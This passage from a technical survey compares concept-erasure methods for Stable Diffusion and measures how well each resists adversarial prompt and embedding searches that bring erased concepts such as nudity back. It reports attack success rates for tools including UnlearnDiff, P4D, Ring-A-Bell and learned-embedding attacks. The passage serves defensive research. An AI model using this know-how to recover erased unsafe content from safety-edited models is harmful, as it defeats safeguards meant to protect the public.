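| LoRAs added, closed-form fusion, all steps equally likely | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The closed-form step alone leaves two thirds of the targets recognisable. Closed-form fusion preserves many of the retained faces that the weighted sum would lose, but it erases the targets somewhat less well. Training on the later denoising steps then substantially improves both erasure and retention. Lu and colleagues caution that the gain from this training is small when there are few targets or when their names share no words.

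The weights in the weighted sum add up to one, so with 100 LoRAs, each acts at 1% of its strength on average. Together they still erase almost everyone, probably because the LoRAs for different celebrities push in similar directions and their effects accumulate on any person's name.

Fusion also makes the edit harder to describe as low-rank. By the same argument as for UCE, the rank of $W^* - W$ can be as high as the number of embeddings in the first sum. One hundred names of two tokens each allow a rank of up to 200 in a matrix with 768 columns, and using several prompts per name raises the limit further. As more targets are added, fewer directions remain in which the edit leaves a retained concept unchanged. This is consistent with the decline in MACE's overall score between 10 and 100 celebrities, which Lu and colleagues name as an obstacle to erasing thousands. SuPLoRA and HyperErase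 are two other low-rank methods for handling many concepts.

### Adding a gate

In the worked example, a linear edit moves the neighbour in proportion to its overlap with the target, so no value of $\lambda$ could move the target and leave the neighbour alone. A threshold can separate them, because the squared length of the component along the target's direction is 1 for the target and 0.64 for the neighbour. An edit that acts only when this value is above 0.8 would leave the neighbour untouched.

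GLoCE, or gated low-rank adaptation for concept erasure, uses a smooth version of such a threshold. Lee, Lim and Chun, in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, apply it to image features at the outputs of the model's layers. With $X$ for the features at one image position, the method replaces $X$ with

$$f(X) = (1 - s(X))\,X + s(X)\,(PX + b)$$

where the gate $s(X)$ is close to 1 for the target and close to 0 for everything else.

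The matrix $P$ and vector $b$ come from a few generated images of the target, such as George Clooney, and of an anchor, such as "a person". A single image contributes thousands of feature vectors, because it has many positions and passes through many denoising steps. In one layer with 640 channels, Lee and colleagues found that a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation within each concept. Let $V_t$ and $V_a$ hold the main directions for the target and anchor, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_a$ their average features. Written out, the replacement is

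$$PX + b = \eta\left[\mu_a + V_a V_a^\top (I - V_t V_t^\top)(X - \mu_t)\right]$$

The program subtracts the target's average, removes the target's main directions, keeps only what lies along the anchor's main directions, and adds the anchor's average. It then scales the result by $\eta$.

This design extends LEACE, which prevents any linear predictor from recovering a concept while changing the features as little as possible. GLoCE treats the component along $V_t$ as the information to remove. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, and the later layers of a U-Net are nonlinear, so they might still be able to reconstruct a face.

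In GLoCE, "low-rank" describes the matrix $P$, not the change to the features. That change is $PX + b - X$, and $P - I$ has nearly full rank. GLoCE discards all but a few directions of the original features wherever the gate is open. The gate is essential because without it GLoCE would do the same to the whole image.

Lee and colleagues define the gate as

$$s(X) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\left(\|V^\top(X - \beta)\|^2 - \gamma\right)\right)$$

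where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The vector $\beta$ is the average feature for a broader term such as "a celebrity", and $V$ holds the directions in which the target most strongly departs from it. Subtracting $\beta$ makes the gate respond to what is particular to George Clooney and less to what he shares with Morgan Freeman.

To set the threshold $\gamma$, the program uses images of concepts whose text embeddings resemble the target's. It finds the largest squared length $\|V^\top(X - \beta)\|^2$ across the positions in each image, then sets $\gamma$ to the mean of these maxima plus a multiple of their variance. The slope $\alpha$ is steep, so the gate switches almost fully on or off. None of this requires training, but the user must choose three ranks, $\eta$ and a tolerance.

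The gate favours retained concepts because it opens only for features that exceed the usual maximum for similar ones. It may stay closed for a target that barely differs from related concepts, which may be why GLoCE mostly failed to erase the Chesapeake Bay retriever in the test by Shi and colleagues. Because the gate switches on and off, a developer cannot merge the edit into the model's fixed weights, so GLoCE remains a detachable module. CPE, another erasure method, also uses a nonlinear component to protect retained concepts.

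### Different limits for different layers

A developer who wants an edit that merges into the weights can instead confine it to directions that retained concepts hardly use. Hierarchical orthogonal subspace erasure (*HOSE*; Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a separate limit for each part of the U-Net.

HOSE first collects the embeddings of retained captions as the columns of a matrix $C_P$ and computes the eigenvectors of $C_P C_P^\top$. A large eigenvalue marks a direction that the retained captions use heavily. The method divides every eigenvalue by the largest one and keeps only the eigenvectors whose result is below a threshold $\varepsilon$. A matrix $P$ projects onto these editable directions. For one target $c$ with anchor $c'$, let $d = c - c'$. The weight change is then

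$$\Delta W = -\,\frac{W d\,(Pd)^\top}{\|Pd\|^2}$$

This is a rank-one edit that does not affect embeddings outside the editable directions. It also gives the target and anchor exactly the same output, since $(W + \Delta W)\,d = 0$.

Requiring the target and anchor to produce the same output is a weaker condition than UCE's, which requires the target to produce the anchor's old output. If HOSE protects the neighbour $(0.8, 0.6)$ in the worked example, only one direction remains editable, and the edit moves both the target and the anchor to about $(0.57, 0.43)$. The neighbour does not change, but the anchor moves further than the target. With 768 dimensions, far more directions can remain editable, but the anchor's output is preserved only if the retained captions cover it. The formula also divides by $\|Pd\|^2$, so a target that differs from its anchor mainly in protected directions requires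 a large weight change.

All layers receive the same text embeddings, so $C_P C_P^\top$ is the same for each. The thresholds make the edit vary with depth. Wei and colleagues chose them by hand for Stable Diffusion 1.4. They started with one value for all layers, lowered it in the early layers until distortions disappeared, and raised it in the later layers until the concept was gone.

| Cross-attention layers | Threshold for nudity and violence | Threshold for artistic style |
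|---|---|---|
| First five of the down path | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Last of the down path | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Middle block and first five of the up path | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Last four of the up path | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The reasoning is that early layers handle outlines and textures, which all concepts share, whereas later layers separate concepts better. In an experiment that partly supports this, adding the same amount of random noise to a cross-attention layer changed the final latent more when the layer was early. Noise in the last four layers had the least effect, but Wei and colleagues still restricted editing there because those layers are close to the output.

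The six layers with the loosest limit include layers 8 and 9, which LocoGen identified as controlling style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both methods therefore focus on the same part of the U-Net, although HOSE does so through manual tuning and also edits the other ten layers.

Wei and colleagues compared these thresholds with simpler and more detailed alternatives. The table gives NudeNet detections on I2P prompts, along with CLIP score and FID on ordinary captions:

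| Thresholds | All detections | Female breasts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 560 | 236 | 26.38 | 32.57 |
| Strict in every layer | 178 | 74 | 26.20 | 31.26 |
| Loose in every layer | 54 | 21 | 25.25 | 40.28 |
| Three levels | 116 | 56 | 26.12 | 34.87 |
| One threshold per layer | 139 | 59 | 26.18 | 34.82 |

The three-level version lies halfway between the two uniform versions in total detections. Linear interpolation between those two gives an FID of 35.8 and a CLIP score of 25.7 at that point, so varying the threshold seems to improve FID by about 0.9 points and CLIP score by about 0.4. The benefit is modest, and the table has no intermediate uniform threshold to confirm it. In detections of female breasts, the most relevant category, the three-level version is closer to the strict version.

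Using one threshold per layer gave almost the same image quality but more detections, so finer control did not help, at least with the values Wei and colleagues tried. Two other rows of their comparison supposedly show HOSE without its projection or without its layer levels, but the numbers are identical to the paper's figures for UCE and for SPEED, an earlier projection method. These rows therefore compare HOSE with those methods and don't isolate the effect of either component.

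The formula equalises target and anchor at any threshold that leaves part of $d$ editable, so it does not explain why strict thresholds erase less. The likely reason is that I2P prompts seldom contain the exact embeddings used in the edit. An edit limited to a narrow set of directions may work on prompts that contain the word "nudity" but not on descriptions that imply it.

### Starting from the directions that matter

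HOSE weighs directions only by how much retained captions use them. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) compare how important weights are for the target and for a safe alternative, then use the result to decide where training starts.

The comparison needs matched pairs of images. For nudity, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 1,100 images and an image-editing model clothed the people in them, keeping the pose and background. After filtering, 1,000 pairs remained. The training target resembles ESD's, but the safe version of the scene replaces the empty prompt:

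$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{safe}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{safe}})$$

Both predictions come from the frozen original model. In the first phase, the model receives captions and their images, with the images supplied through IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a picture serve as part of the prompt. The second phase uses only captions, because users of the finished model will supply only text.

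The weight change builds on DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the length of each column of a matrix from its direction:

$$W' = m\,\frac{V + BA}{\|V + BA\|_c}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_c$ gives the length of each column, and $m$ contains the new lengths. Kim and colleagues observed that edits that rotated the columns more also changed the image layout more, so they wanted training to rotate the columns only where this helped erase the concept.

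To find those places, they measure the Fisher information of each weight. In practice, this is the average squared gradient of the loss, which is large for weights that strongly affect the prediction. They first remove the part of the gradient that would only lengthen or shorten a column. With $F^f$ for the unsafe images and $F^r$ for the safe ones, row $i$ of the matrix gets the score

$$I_i = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{F^f_{ij}}{F^r_{ij} + \epsilon}}$$

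where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score means that a coordinate of the key or value vector matters much more for nude images than for clothed ones. SalUn's mask cannot make this distinction.

The starting matrices $B$ and $A$ minimise $\|\text{diag}(I)(W - BA)\|^2$. Their product is the best low-rank approximation of $W$ when errors in high-scoring rows are weighted more heavily, and a singular value decomposition finds them directly. Kim and colleagues then set $V = W - BA$, so the model is unchanged when training begins. An ordinary LoRA starts with $BA = 0$, but here $BA$ starts as a part of the original weights that matters for the target, so training can adjust that part immediately.

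The scores apply to whole rows, so the method cannot single out a particular text direction. Despite the method's name, the total weight change may not be low-rank. At rank 4, the difference between the final and initial $BA$ can have rank 8, and rescaling every column can make the total change full-rank. The method trains only 0.05% of the model's parameters, but that does not guarantee that any text embedding is unaffected.

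An ablation separates the effect of the training target from that of the type of weight change. The table gives the share of I2P prompts that still produced nudity, according to an image classifier. For the unedited model, it was 51%.

| What training changes | ESD's target | Paired target |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.00% | 6.67% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.00% | 4.33% |
| DoRA with Fisher-weighted start | 6.33% | 2.67% |

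The paired target lowered the figure in every row, most of all for ordinary LoRA. The Fisher-weighted version was the best in both columns, but it differs from LoRA both in using DoRA and in starting from weighted matrices. Testing DoRA with ordinary starting values would show whether the Fisher scores help. All the percentages are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests about 300 prompts, so the last improvement, from 4.33% to 2.67%, would be about five images.

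Kim and colleagues also trained one model to erase nudity and Van Gogh's style together. The share of failures rose from 2.67% to 3.67% for nudity and from 1.00% to 2.50% for the style. A single set of low-rank matrices can therefore handle two unrelated concepts with a small increase in failures, but two is far fewer than the one hundred that MACE handles.

### How much rank, and which layers

Kim and colleagues tested ranks of 4, 8, 16 and 32 for erasing nudity. Higher ranks erased less, while FID hardly changed and the images stayed slightly closer to the originals. They conclude that a low rank forces training to concentrate on the main direction of the concept.

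A rank-32 change can do anything that a rank-4 change can, so capacity was not the limit. Another possible explanation is that, with their initialisation method, a higher rank moves more of the original matrix into the part that training adjusts, so the same 1,000 updates may erase less. The result supports a small rank for this training procedure but does not establish how many directions nudity occupies. MACE used rank one for every concept, including nudity, and Lu and colleagues report no comparison with higher ranks.

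For the choice of layers, Kim and colleagues kept the rank at 4 and trained different parts of the U-Net:

| Layers trained | Prompts that still produced nudity | FID | Structural similarity to original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67% | above 21 | 70.7 |
| All except cross-attention | 2.00% | 21.4 | 70.5 |
| Cross-attention only | 2.67% | 16.9 | 75.1 |

The unedited model had an FID of 17.6. Training outside cross-attention erased slightly more nudity but clearly harmed ordinary images. ESD-u has the same tradeoff. Cross-attention is the better place for an edit that should disturb as little as possible. However, the comparison treats all 16 cross-attention layers as a single option, so it doesn't show whether the two or three that LocoGen would select are enough.

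## Searching for prompts that bring the concept back

An edit computed from the word "nudity" changes what that word produces, but many other texts lead to the same images. Defenders can look for those texts before an attacker does. They search for an input that still makes the edited model generate the target concept, erase that input too, and repeat.

### What erasing one word leaves behind

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far an erasure spreads to related words. They compared the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts for "nudity" and for four words of similar meaning. In the original model, the prediction for "naked" was close to the one for "nudity", while those for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" changed considerably, but those for the other three words changed much less. Even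 without a prompt search, the erased model still generated nudity about 20% of the time on ordinary test prompts. *TRCE*, another erasure method, is motivated by the same problem with metaphors, which can imply a concept without naming it.

The worked example from the previous section shows why a closed-form edit has this weakness. The edited layer turns the target embedding (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). But the embedding (2, −1) now produces (1, 0), the target's output before the edit.

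The same is true of real UCE edits. With equal settings in every layer, the edit is equivalent to multiplying the text embeddings by one fixed matrix $B$. Unless $B$ happens to have no inverse, the embedding $B^{-1}c$ gives every layer the keys and values that the target $c$ gave before the edit, so the concept has moved to a different embedding and has not been removed. Real text may not produce that embedding, because the text encoder's outputs fill only part of the 768-dimensional space.

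### The loop as a two-level optimisation

Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta$ the edited weights and $v$ an embedding that the defender can adjust. The loop solves two problems, one inside the other:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, v^*) \quad\text{where}\quad v^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, v) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

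The inner level keeps the weights fixed and adjusts $v$ until the edited model predicts the same noise for $v$ as the original model did for the target. The outer level keeps $v$ fixed and changes the weights so that $v$ no longer brings the concept back. A different embedding may then bring it back, so training alternates between the two levels. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which developers train image classifiers on inputs altered to cause mistakes.

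The inner search takes a lot of compute because it runs the U-Net at every step. *R.A.C.E* (2024), which shortens the search, notes that existing prompt-search tools are too computationally demanding to fit easily into a training loop. Each additional embedding that the outer level erases also affects the retained concepts that overlap with it, so image quality falls as robustness improves. Receler and CPE run similar loops but train small added modules.

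### RECE

RECE avoids running the U-Net by comparing keys and values instead of noise predictions. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start with a UCE edit. They then look for the embedding whose keys and values in the edited model come closest to those of the target in the original:

$$\min_{v}\; \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{new}} v - W_i^{\text{old}} c\|^2 + \lambda\|v\|^2$$

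The sum covers all the key and value matrices. The objective is quadratic in $v$, so setting its derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

$$v = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top} W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)\,c$$

The UCE formula then redirects $v$ to the anchor, and the program computes a new $v$ for the next round. The whole nudity edit took 3.4 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE and about an hour for ESD.

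The penalty on the length of $v$ limits the damage to images for unrelated prompts, which deteriorated noticeably without it. Gong and colleagues point out that erasing a zero vector would leave the weights unchanged, so erasing a shorter vector should do less harm.

They stopped after three rounds for nudity and one for artistic style. The embeddings derived in the first three rounds still produced nude images, but those from the fourth and fifth did not, and erasing them would have damaged the model for no benefit. An embedding that produces nude images could still have remained. Another round of UCE normally leaves $B$ invertible, so an exact counterpart of the target still exists, and the length penalty may have kept the search from finding it.

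On I2P prompts, NudeNet found 646 exposed body parts in images from the unedited model, 186 after UCE and 66 after RECE. The extra erasure had only small side effects. FID, measured here against the original model's own images, rose from 1.8 with UCE to 2.8 with RECE, and CLIP score fell from 31.3 to 31.0.

Robustness improved less. Gong and colleagues tested the models with UnlearnDiff and P4D, which use a model's weights to search for prompts, and with Ring-A-Bell, which doesn't need the weights.

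| Attack success rate | UCE | Concept Ablation | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| P4D | 80% | 61% | 65% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 33% | 25% | 13% |

Concept Ablation, which uses no search, did as well as RECE or slightly better on the first two tests. But it changed the entire U-Net, while RECE changed about 2% of it.

The search also inherits the target word's biases. RECE reduced detections of female nudity by 96%, from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity by only 82%, from 56 to 10. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to the word "nudity". When they prompted the original model with it, 60 images contained 89 exposed female body parts and one male part. An embedding that imitates this word will mostly produce images of women, so the loop erases the rest of the concept less thoroughly.

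### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, run the two-level loop on noise predictions. Their method, AdvUnlearn, applies ESD's loss to the embedding found by the search and adds a term for retained prompts $\tilde c$:

$$\ell(\theta, v^*) = \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, v^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, t, \tilde c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t, \tilde c)\big\|^2$$

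The second term penalises any change in the predictions for retained prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 243 of these by adding the names of everyday objects to "a photo of", and used a language model to remove any that related to the target. Each training step uses five of the retained prompts.

The results for nudity show why they added this term, and also why they eventually left the U-Net alone. The attack here is UnlearnDiffAtk, another name for UnlearnDiff:

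| Method | Part trained | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73% | 18.2 |
| ESD with search | U-Net | 43% | 26.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 65% | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 4% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21% | 19.3 |

In the U-Net, adding the search to ESD lowered the attack success rate by 30 percentage points but badly damaged ordinary images. The retention term repaired most of this damage but shrank the reduction to 9 points. Training the text encoder instead worked much better, and Zhang and colleagues did this for all their main results. They cite Basu and colleagues' causal tracing study as one reason for trying it. The result is discouraging for U-Net edits, although it comes from ESD, which trains large parts of the network, and not from a low-rank edit to a few layers.

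The text-encoder version also resisted the attack on other concepts. The attack succeeded for 2% of prompts when the erased concept was Van Gogh's style, compared with 36% for ESD, and for 6% when it was churches, compared with 60%. Erasing nudity still reduced quality somewhat, lowering the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.311 to 0.290, a larger drop than ESD caused.

The search also slows training. With 30 steps per search, one training iteration takes 79 seconds on a single GPU, so the full 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours. Reducing the search to one step cuts this to a little over three hours, but the attack success rate for nudity rises from 21% to 29%.

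### STEREO

In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) argue that the loop works well for search but poorly for producing the final model, so they use it only to collect embeddings and discard the resulting weights.

In the first stage, the program alternates between erasing the target from the U-Net and learning a new embedding that reproduces images of the target. Each search takes 3,000 iterations. In the second stage, the program returns to the original weights and erases all the embeddings in a single round of training. Let $\Delta_p$ be the difference that a prompt or embedding $p$ makes to the original model's noise prediction. Leaving out a rescaling of part of each difference, the training target is

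$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, t) + (\eta - 1)\left[\Delta_a - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_{v_i}\right]$$

The $K$ embeddings $v_i$ push the prediction away from the target. Averaging them keeps a larger $K$ from outweighing the prompt $a$, which pulls the other way. Srivatsan and colleagues call $a$ an anchor, but unlike the anchors elsewhere in this report, it contains the target. If $a$ is "parachute in the sky", subtracting the parachute leaves the sky. GPT-4 wrote 200 such prompts for each concept, and the method needs no other retained data.

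An ablation on nudity supports the second stage. After the first stage, Ring-A-Bell never succeeded, but a learned-embedding attack still succeeded 55% of the time. FID had also risen from 14.1 to 50.3, so the model was almost useless. When the collected embeddings were used with ESD's loss, the learned-embedding attack succeeded 36% of the time and FID was 38.1. With Concept Ablation's loss, the attack succeeded 86% of the time and FID was 19.9. With STEREO's own loss, the attack succeeded 4% of the time and FID was about 15 to 16 (the paper reports both 15.07 and 15.70).

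Few collected embeddings are needed. With the same loss, the learned-embedding attack succeeded 46% of the time with no collected embeddings, 8% with one, and 4% with two.

Srivatsan and colleagues also compared STEREO with earlier methods on 95 nudity prompts. The learned-embedding test, called Circumventing Concept Erasure, is harder to resist because it does not have to find real words:

| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | Learned embedding | FID | CLIP score |
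|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 75% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 14.1 | 31.3 |
| MACE | 6% | 42% | 5% | 66% | 13.4 | 29.4 |
| RECE | 4% | 53% | 9% | 46% | 14.9 | 30.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1% | 3% | 0% | 66% | 15.8 | 29.3 |
| STEREO | 1% | 4% | 2% | 4% | 15.7 | 30.2 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO resist text attacks about equally well, but only STEREO also resists learned embeddings. When the erased concept was tench, a kind of fish, the learned-embedding attack succeeded 91% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 10% against STEREO. For Van Gogh's style, it succeeded 52% and 17% of the time. *SuMa* (2025), a paper on a rival method whose developers have no stake in STEREO's success, also reports that AdvUnlearn fails the learned-embedding test and that STEREO passes it, with some loss of image quality.

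STEREO's advantage may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, the test resembles STEREO's training more closely than its competitors' training. Both the test and STEREO's first stage learn embeddings from images of the target, although Srivatsan and colleagues used different images for each. Second, results depend heavily on who runs the attack. When Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn with the same tool, the attack succeeded 39% of the time for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 24% for tench, far below the figures in the STEREO paper.

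STEREO is slower than closed-form methods, and Srivatsan and colleagues say that it may struggle to erase several concepts at once. It trains the same weights as ESD-x for styles and as ESD-u for nudity and objects, so it isn't a localised edit.

### AEGIS: keeping other concepts without retained data

AdvUnlearn protects retained concepts through a list of 243 prompts, which can cover only a small part of what the model can draw. Li and colleagues also worry that retained images or prompts could contain traces of the target and teach it to the model again. AEGIS uses no such data. Its retention loss is the squared distance between the current and original weights:

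$$\ell_{\text{retain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

Simply adding this to the erasure loss would oppose the erasure throughout training. AEGIS instead compares the gradients of the two losses, $g_e$ for erasure and $g_r = \theta - \theta_0$ for retention. If they agree, training uses $g_e$ alone. If they conflict, it uses

$$\hat g = g_e - \omega\,\frac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

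A conflict occurs when the erasure step would move the weights further from their original values. At $\omega = 1$, the correction removes exactly the part of the step that points away from those values, so training can only move the weights perpendicular to that direction. The method starts with $\omega = 0$ so that erasure can begin, then adjusts $\omega$ during training.

AEGIS also runs two searches, each taking only one step per training iteration. One finds an adversarial embedding to erase, as in AdvUnlearn. The other finds a replacement for the target word in ESD's formula, which would otherwise push the model away from only the word "nudity". This replacement stays close to how both the original and the edited model respond to the target, and Li and colleagues take it to represent the centre of the group of related words. An appendix describes it as far from that centre, but the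 update rule supports the first description.

For nudity, the attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk was 8%, compared with 14% for STEREO in the same test. Under P4D it was 12%, compared with 46% for STEREO. FID was 17.4, against 16.7 for the unedited model. The comparison with AdvUnlearn is less useful, because Li and colleagues used its weaker U-Net version. The FID and CLIP score they list for it match those that Zhang and colleagues reported for the text-encoder version.

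The second search accounts for most of the robustness:

| Version | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Full AEGIS | 8% | 17.4 |
| Retained prompts instead of the weight penalty | 10% | 18.2 |
| No gradient correction | 26% | 19.8 |
| No replacement for the target word | 52% | 17.5 |

The weight penalty did slightly better than retained prompts, so a defender apparently does not need them. But a small average change to the weights does not guarantee that the model keeps closely related concepts, and FID on general captions would hardly change if it lost them.

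AEGIS also worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 27% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the different text encoder and training data make the concept harder to isolate. Their main tests use three tools that search for text prompts, so they do not show whether AEGIS resists learned embeddings.

### Removed or only harder to reach

If a search finds no prompt that brings the concept back, the model may have lost the ability to generate it (removal), or it may still be able to generate it, but only from inputs that the search did not find (concealment).

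*Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024) examines five common erasure methods and concludes that they mainly conceal concepts, breaking the link between the prompt and the concept but leaving the concept recoverable. It proposes two scores, both measured as the edited model receives increasing guidance towards the target concept. The concept retrieval score compares the edited model's latents with those of the original model. The concept confidence score estimates how likely the resulting images are to belong to the target concept. High scores are good evidence of concealment under light guidance but weaker evidence under heavy guidance, where the input itself may supply much of the concept.

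*M-ErasureBench* (2025) extends robustness testing beyond text prompts to learned embeddings and latents derived from existing images. Erasure methods performed well against text prompts but mostly failed against the other two input types. With these inputs, the erased concept reappeared in over 90% of cases when the tester had access to the weights.

The failure on latents is expected with key and value edits, because a latent derived from an image can already contain the concept, and the unedited weights then only have to complete it.

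When a learned embedding brings back an erased concept, defenders can reasonably reply that this does not prove the concept was still in the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that the technique for learning such embeddings was designed to teach a model new things, including objects absent from its training data.

STEREO's results weaken this reply. If learned embeddings could supply any missing concept, they should also have succeeded against STEREO, but they recovered nudity only 4% of the time. So the embeddings that succeeded against AdvUnlearn probably relied on something AdvUnlearn had left in place. STEREO may also have blocked only this particular kind of search, and a different or longer search would succeed.

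Whether concealing a concept is enough depends on who controls the model. When a model runs on a company's server, users can usually submit only text, so concealment may be enough, and AdvUnlearn already provides a good deal of it. When a model is downloadable, which is the main reason for editing weights, users can supply embeddings and latents directly.

A clean test of removal would run the same search on the edited model and on a model trained without the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.1 comes closest to the latter, since its developers filtered sexual images out of the training data. But Gong and colleagues counted 485 exposed body parts in its images for I2P prompts, compared with 646 for version 1.4, so it is a poor substitute.

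## Methods that combine masks, prompt search and small edits

Some researchers combine these techniques, using masks or gates to limit the collateral damage that prompt search adds.

A paper by Maharana, Sharma, Sinha, Mali, Kankanhalli and Mandal may combine prompt search, masks and low-rank edits. According to Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), their method searches for adversarial prompts, uses "region-specific weight masking" to find a concept in the U-Net's layers, and suppresses the concept with low-rank edits layer by layer. It also erases concepts more thoroughly than earlier methods and does less collateral damage, according to the thesis.

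That account is second-hand, two sentences long, and gives no numbers. It also doesn't match the abstract of the work it cites, *Towards robust concept erasure in diffusion models* (2024). The abstract describes knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The training losses are the Cramer-Wold distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which both measure how far apart probability distributions are. The abstract doesn't mention prompt search, masks or low-rank edits.

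An abstract can leave out such details, but the thesis is unreliable here. The same passage describes ESD as having a regulariser that keeps other images close to the original model's, but ESD's loss has no such term. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that the full combination exists or that it works.

Two other combined methods, Receler and CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser), leave the original weights unchanged and add small trained modules to every cross-attention layer, so neither looks for the layers that control a concept.

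| | Receler | CPE |
|---|---|---|
| What the module changes | Output of each cross-attention layer | Keys and values |
| What limits the change | Image mask, during training | Gate that responds to the prompt |
| What the prompt search tries to match | Noise predictions | Keys and values |
| Retained concepts in the loss | None | A few that resemble the target |

### Receler

Editing a model's keys and values so that it no longer draws a "car" may not stop it from drawing a jeep. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) therefore changes the image features instead. It adds a module called an eraser after each cross-attention layer $l$, which adds a correction $o^l$ to that layer's output. The erasers have 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net, or about 3.2 million for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is about 16 times as many as a rank-4 change to every key and value matrix would need.

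The erasers train on ESD's loss, and a second loss confines them to part of the picture. The program averages the original model's attention maps for the target's tokens over the layers at 16×16, then applies a threshold to get a mask $M$. With $M$ enlarged to the size of each layer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\|\,o^l \odot (1 - M)\,\big\|^2$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. It penalises any correction outside the area that the target occupies. The mask only guides training, so the erasers have to learn from the features alone where to act.

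All the training latents come from prompts for the target concept. When the target is a dog, the loss trains the erasers to preserve the grass behind the dog, but no training prompts are for cats, so any protection for similar concepts is indirect.

The prompt search follows the two-level loop, except that it keeps the target's embedding fixed and adjusts only some extra vectors appended to it.

### What each part of Receler contributes

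Huang and colleagues tested Receler on the ten class names of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and trained a separate model to erase each class. ChatGPT wrote 50 paraphrased prompts per class, including a description of a stealth bomber for "airplane". An object detector then looked for the erased class in 150 images from these prompts, and for the right object in images of the other nine classes. The averages over the ten models are as follows:

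| Version | Erased class detected | Retained classes detected |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| ESD's loss, all weights trained | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Erasers and mask | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Erasers and adversarial prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| Full Receler | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Training small erasers instead of the whole model contributed least. It lowered detections of the erased class by 4.5 percentage points and raised detections of retained classes by 2.2. Adding the mask and the prompt search together then lowered the first figure by a further 17.3 points and raised the second by a further 4.7.

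Removing the prompt search from full Receler raises detections of the erased class by 8.7 points. Removing the mask raises them by only 3.3 points but lowers the score on retained classes by 5.9 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the search mainly strengthens erasure and the mask mainly protects other classes.

The mask also improves erasure, which is more surprising because it only restricts what the erasers can do. Adding it to the erasers alone cut detections of the erased class from 34.9% to 26.3%. Huang and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps erasers without a mask reduce the loss partly by altering the background, which changes with the wording of the prompt, and the mask forces them to learn the object's appearance instead.

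The prompt search also seems to do less harm with a mask. It lowered the retained score by 1.2 points without a mask and raised it by 2.3 points with one. These differences are small, and the table has no error bars, so they may be due to chance.

The results behind these averages differ widely between classes. After erasure, cats appeared in under 1% of images from paraphrased prompts, but automobiles still appeared in 62%, and in 47% of images from the plain prompt. Automobiles, which Huang and colleagues use as an example to motivate Receler, are the class it erases least well.

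Collateral damage was also uneven. Erasing an animal lowered the retained score by 7.7 points on average, compared with 3.0 for a vehicle. One would expect this, since six of the ten classes are animals and the loss protects backgrounds but not similar concepts.

The ablation measures robustness only with paraphrases, so it doesn't show how much each part helps against a deliberate attack. Against full Receler, P4D succeeded 31% of the time on nudity and Ring-A-Bell 1%. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 59% of the time on violence, possibly in part because violence is harder than an airplane to outline with a mask.

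Receler has a bias similar to RECE's. On I2P prompts, detections of female breasts and genitalia fell from 284 to 14, while those of male breasts and genitalia fell only from 49 to 21. Detections of male genitalia alone rose from 7 to 9. The cause is probably the same, since both methods start from the word "nudity".

### CPE's case against linear edits

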